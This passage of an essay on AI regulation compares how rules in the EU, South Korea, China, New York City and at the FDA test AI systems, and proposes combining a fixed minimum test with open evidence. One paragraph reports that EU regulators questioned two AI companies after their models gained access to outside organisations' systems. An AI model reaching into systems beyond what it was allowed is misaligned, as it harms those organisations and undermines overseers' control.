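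The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model. In it, the provider describes its evaluations and safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and names foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This is close to an assurance case. The code requires every signatory to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But two developers can both follow the code while testing their models' hacking skills on different tasks and setting different thresholds.

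The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

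So far the AI Office has mostly requested information from companies. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training methods (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The evaluation unit therefore has roughly one person for each of these companies. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

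Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of reporting by Euronews, describes requests the AI Office sent to both companies after their models gained access to outside organisations' systems. The Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could even recall models "in extreme cases". By early December the Commission had apparently not announced a recall or a fine under these rules, so outsiders do not know what evidence it will accept.

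Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters "another way". If he is right, even companies that rejected the code are coming to be judged by it. Legally, those companies have to comply with the Act, not the code, which could leave room for a quite different method.

### South Korea and China

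South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes some hiring and loan decisions, must manage its risks, protect users, provide for human supervision and keep documents showing what they did. The Act encourages certification but doesn't prescribe a test, so like the EU AI Act, it leaves open what evidence companies use. The government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines, so little is known yet about how it judges the documents.

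China fixes much more for chatbots and other public generative AI services. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, sets sample sizes and pass marks for providers' security assessments. When people check the answers, they must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

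Many of the forbidden answers are political, so the test measures compliance with censorship as well as safety. The pass marks are exact, but the provider chooses much of the test because it compiles the question bank itself, within rules on size and coverage.

### Do fixed tests keep their promises?

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Measure | Test data | Pass mark | Outside check before use |
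|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Impact ratio | Actual use, with exceptions | None | Independent auditor |
| FDA change plans | Manufacturer proposes it | Manufacturer proposes them | Manufacturer proposes it | FDA reviews the plan |
| Article 55 and the code | Provider chooses it | Provider chooses them | Provider sets and justifies it | External evaluators in some cases |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Company chooses it | Company chooses them | None | Voluntary |
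| China, public generative AI | Shares of acceptable answers and refusals | Provider's question bank | 90%, 95% and 5% | Authority reviews the provider's filing |

New York's audits only partly support the first argument for fixed tests, that people can compare the results. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 by definition, but Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of the 116 audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the "most selected" group. Some audits pooled data from several employers, so readers couldn't tell how the tool had treated one employer's applicants. At least one auditor ran the calculation on randomly generated scores. To get comparable results, lawmakers have to specify the data and the comparison group as carefully as the formula.

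However, the common format also made it possible for the researchers to find these faults. For instance, one table in the city's worked example shows 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants selected, for a ratio of 0.97. Another lists Hispanic men and women separately, and those rows add up to 172 of 395, which would give a ratio of 0.84. Thirteen extra applicants can't produce 32 extra selections, so at least one table must be wrong. Readers can find this error with simple arithmetic, which would be much harder if the city had described the result in its own words.

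A fixed test gives companies only partial certainty if it has no pass mark. A New York employer knows what to calculate but not whether a result of 0.75 is acceptable. The FDA prescribes no test but gives manufacturers more certainty, because they learn before an update whether the agency accepts their method and threshold. However, officials have to read each plan.

Fixed tests also leave room for self-serving choices. New York employers can't pick a flattering fairness measure, which is an improvement on the AI Act. But they can still argue that the law doesn't cover their tool, and some can choose whose data the auditor uses. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

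### Do fixed tests become outdated, easy to game or unsuitable?

Critics of fixed tests warn that they become outdated. This argument is strong for tests of fast-changing abilities but weak for simple counts of who benefits and who loses, such as the impact ratio. The impact ratio compares outcomes for people, so it works the same way whether a recruiter, a simple formula or a language model makes the selection. By contrast, a set of hacking tasks that only the best models could solve in 2024 might give the AI Office no information about a model in 2026, since every new model would solve them all. Even the Act's threshold of 10^25 calculations is already under review.

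Companies can also optimise for the test. The hiring lottery is an extreme example. More plausibly, an employer could adjust a tool's cut-off scores until the ratios look right, without finding better applicants. China's paired limits on refusals partly guard against this kind of problem, because a chatbot that refused every question would meet the 95% minimum but break the 5% maximum. The limits can't stop a developer from tuning the model to the kinds of question in the bank. In New York, avoiding the audit seems to have been a more serious problem than tuning tools to pass it.

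The strongest objection to a fixed test is that it rarely suits every use, even within hiring. A ratio based on the median is reasonable for an employer that interviews half of its applicants but nearly useless for one that interviews the top ten. Lawmakers could write separate tests for narrow uses, but they would have to keep each one up to date.

### A minimum test plus open evidence

Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by requiring a basic test of everyone and asking each provider for further evidence that suits its system. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was meant to allow this. It provides that an audit shall "include but not be limited to" testing for unequal impact, and the city's rule describes its calculation as a minimum. But Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit covered only the required groups. Auditors did not have to explain what the minimum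 missed, and employers had no reason to pay for more.

A better design would make the open part a separate duty. For hiring tools like the one for nurses, the fixed part could require providers to report, for each group:

- how many people applied and how many the tool selected
- how many applicants' group is unknown
- how many qualified applicants in a checked sample the tool rejected, with a confidence interval
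- which version and cut-off score the figures describe

The provider would then have to explain which risks these figures can't reveal and supply its own evidence on them, such as an experiment with recruiters or a test for disabled applicants. Selection rates and wrong rejections would also each expose problems that the other misses. Choosing applicants by lottery would give similar selection rates across groups but wrongly reject many qualified people. A gap in selection rates could, in turn, reveal prejudice that doesn't show up in the wrong rejections.

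Checking qualifications costs much more than counting selections, so a small provider might need a smaller sample or shared test data. The law should also not presume that a tool is fair in general because it has good figures in the fixed part, since providers would again have little reason to take the open part seriously.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that authorities keep all audits in one public, machine-readable collection and that employers preserve old versions. They spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and sometimes found that an employer had replaced last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. A public collection would let outsiders check the fixed figures, leaving officials more time for the explanations that need expert judgement.

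The FDA's method is another combination, in which the provider proposes the test and an outsider approves it before anyone sees the results. Extending it to most Annex III systems would be hard, because no outsider now reviews them before release and authorities would need many more staff to do so. It would be more practical for the casino's face-recognition system, whose provider must go to a notified body anyway. The notified body could review the test plan before the provider runs it, as long as it didn't help design the test and then judge its own work.
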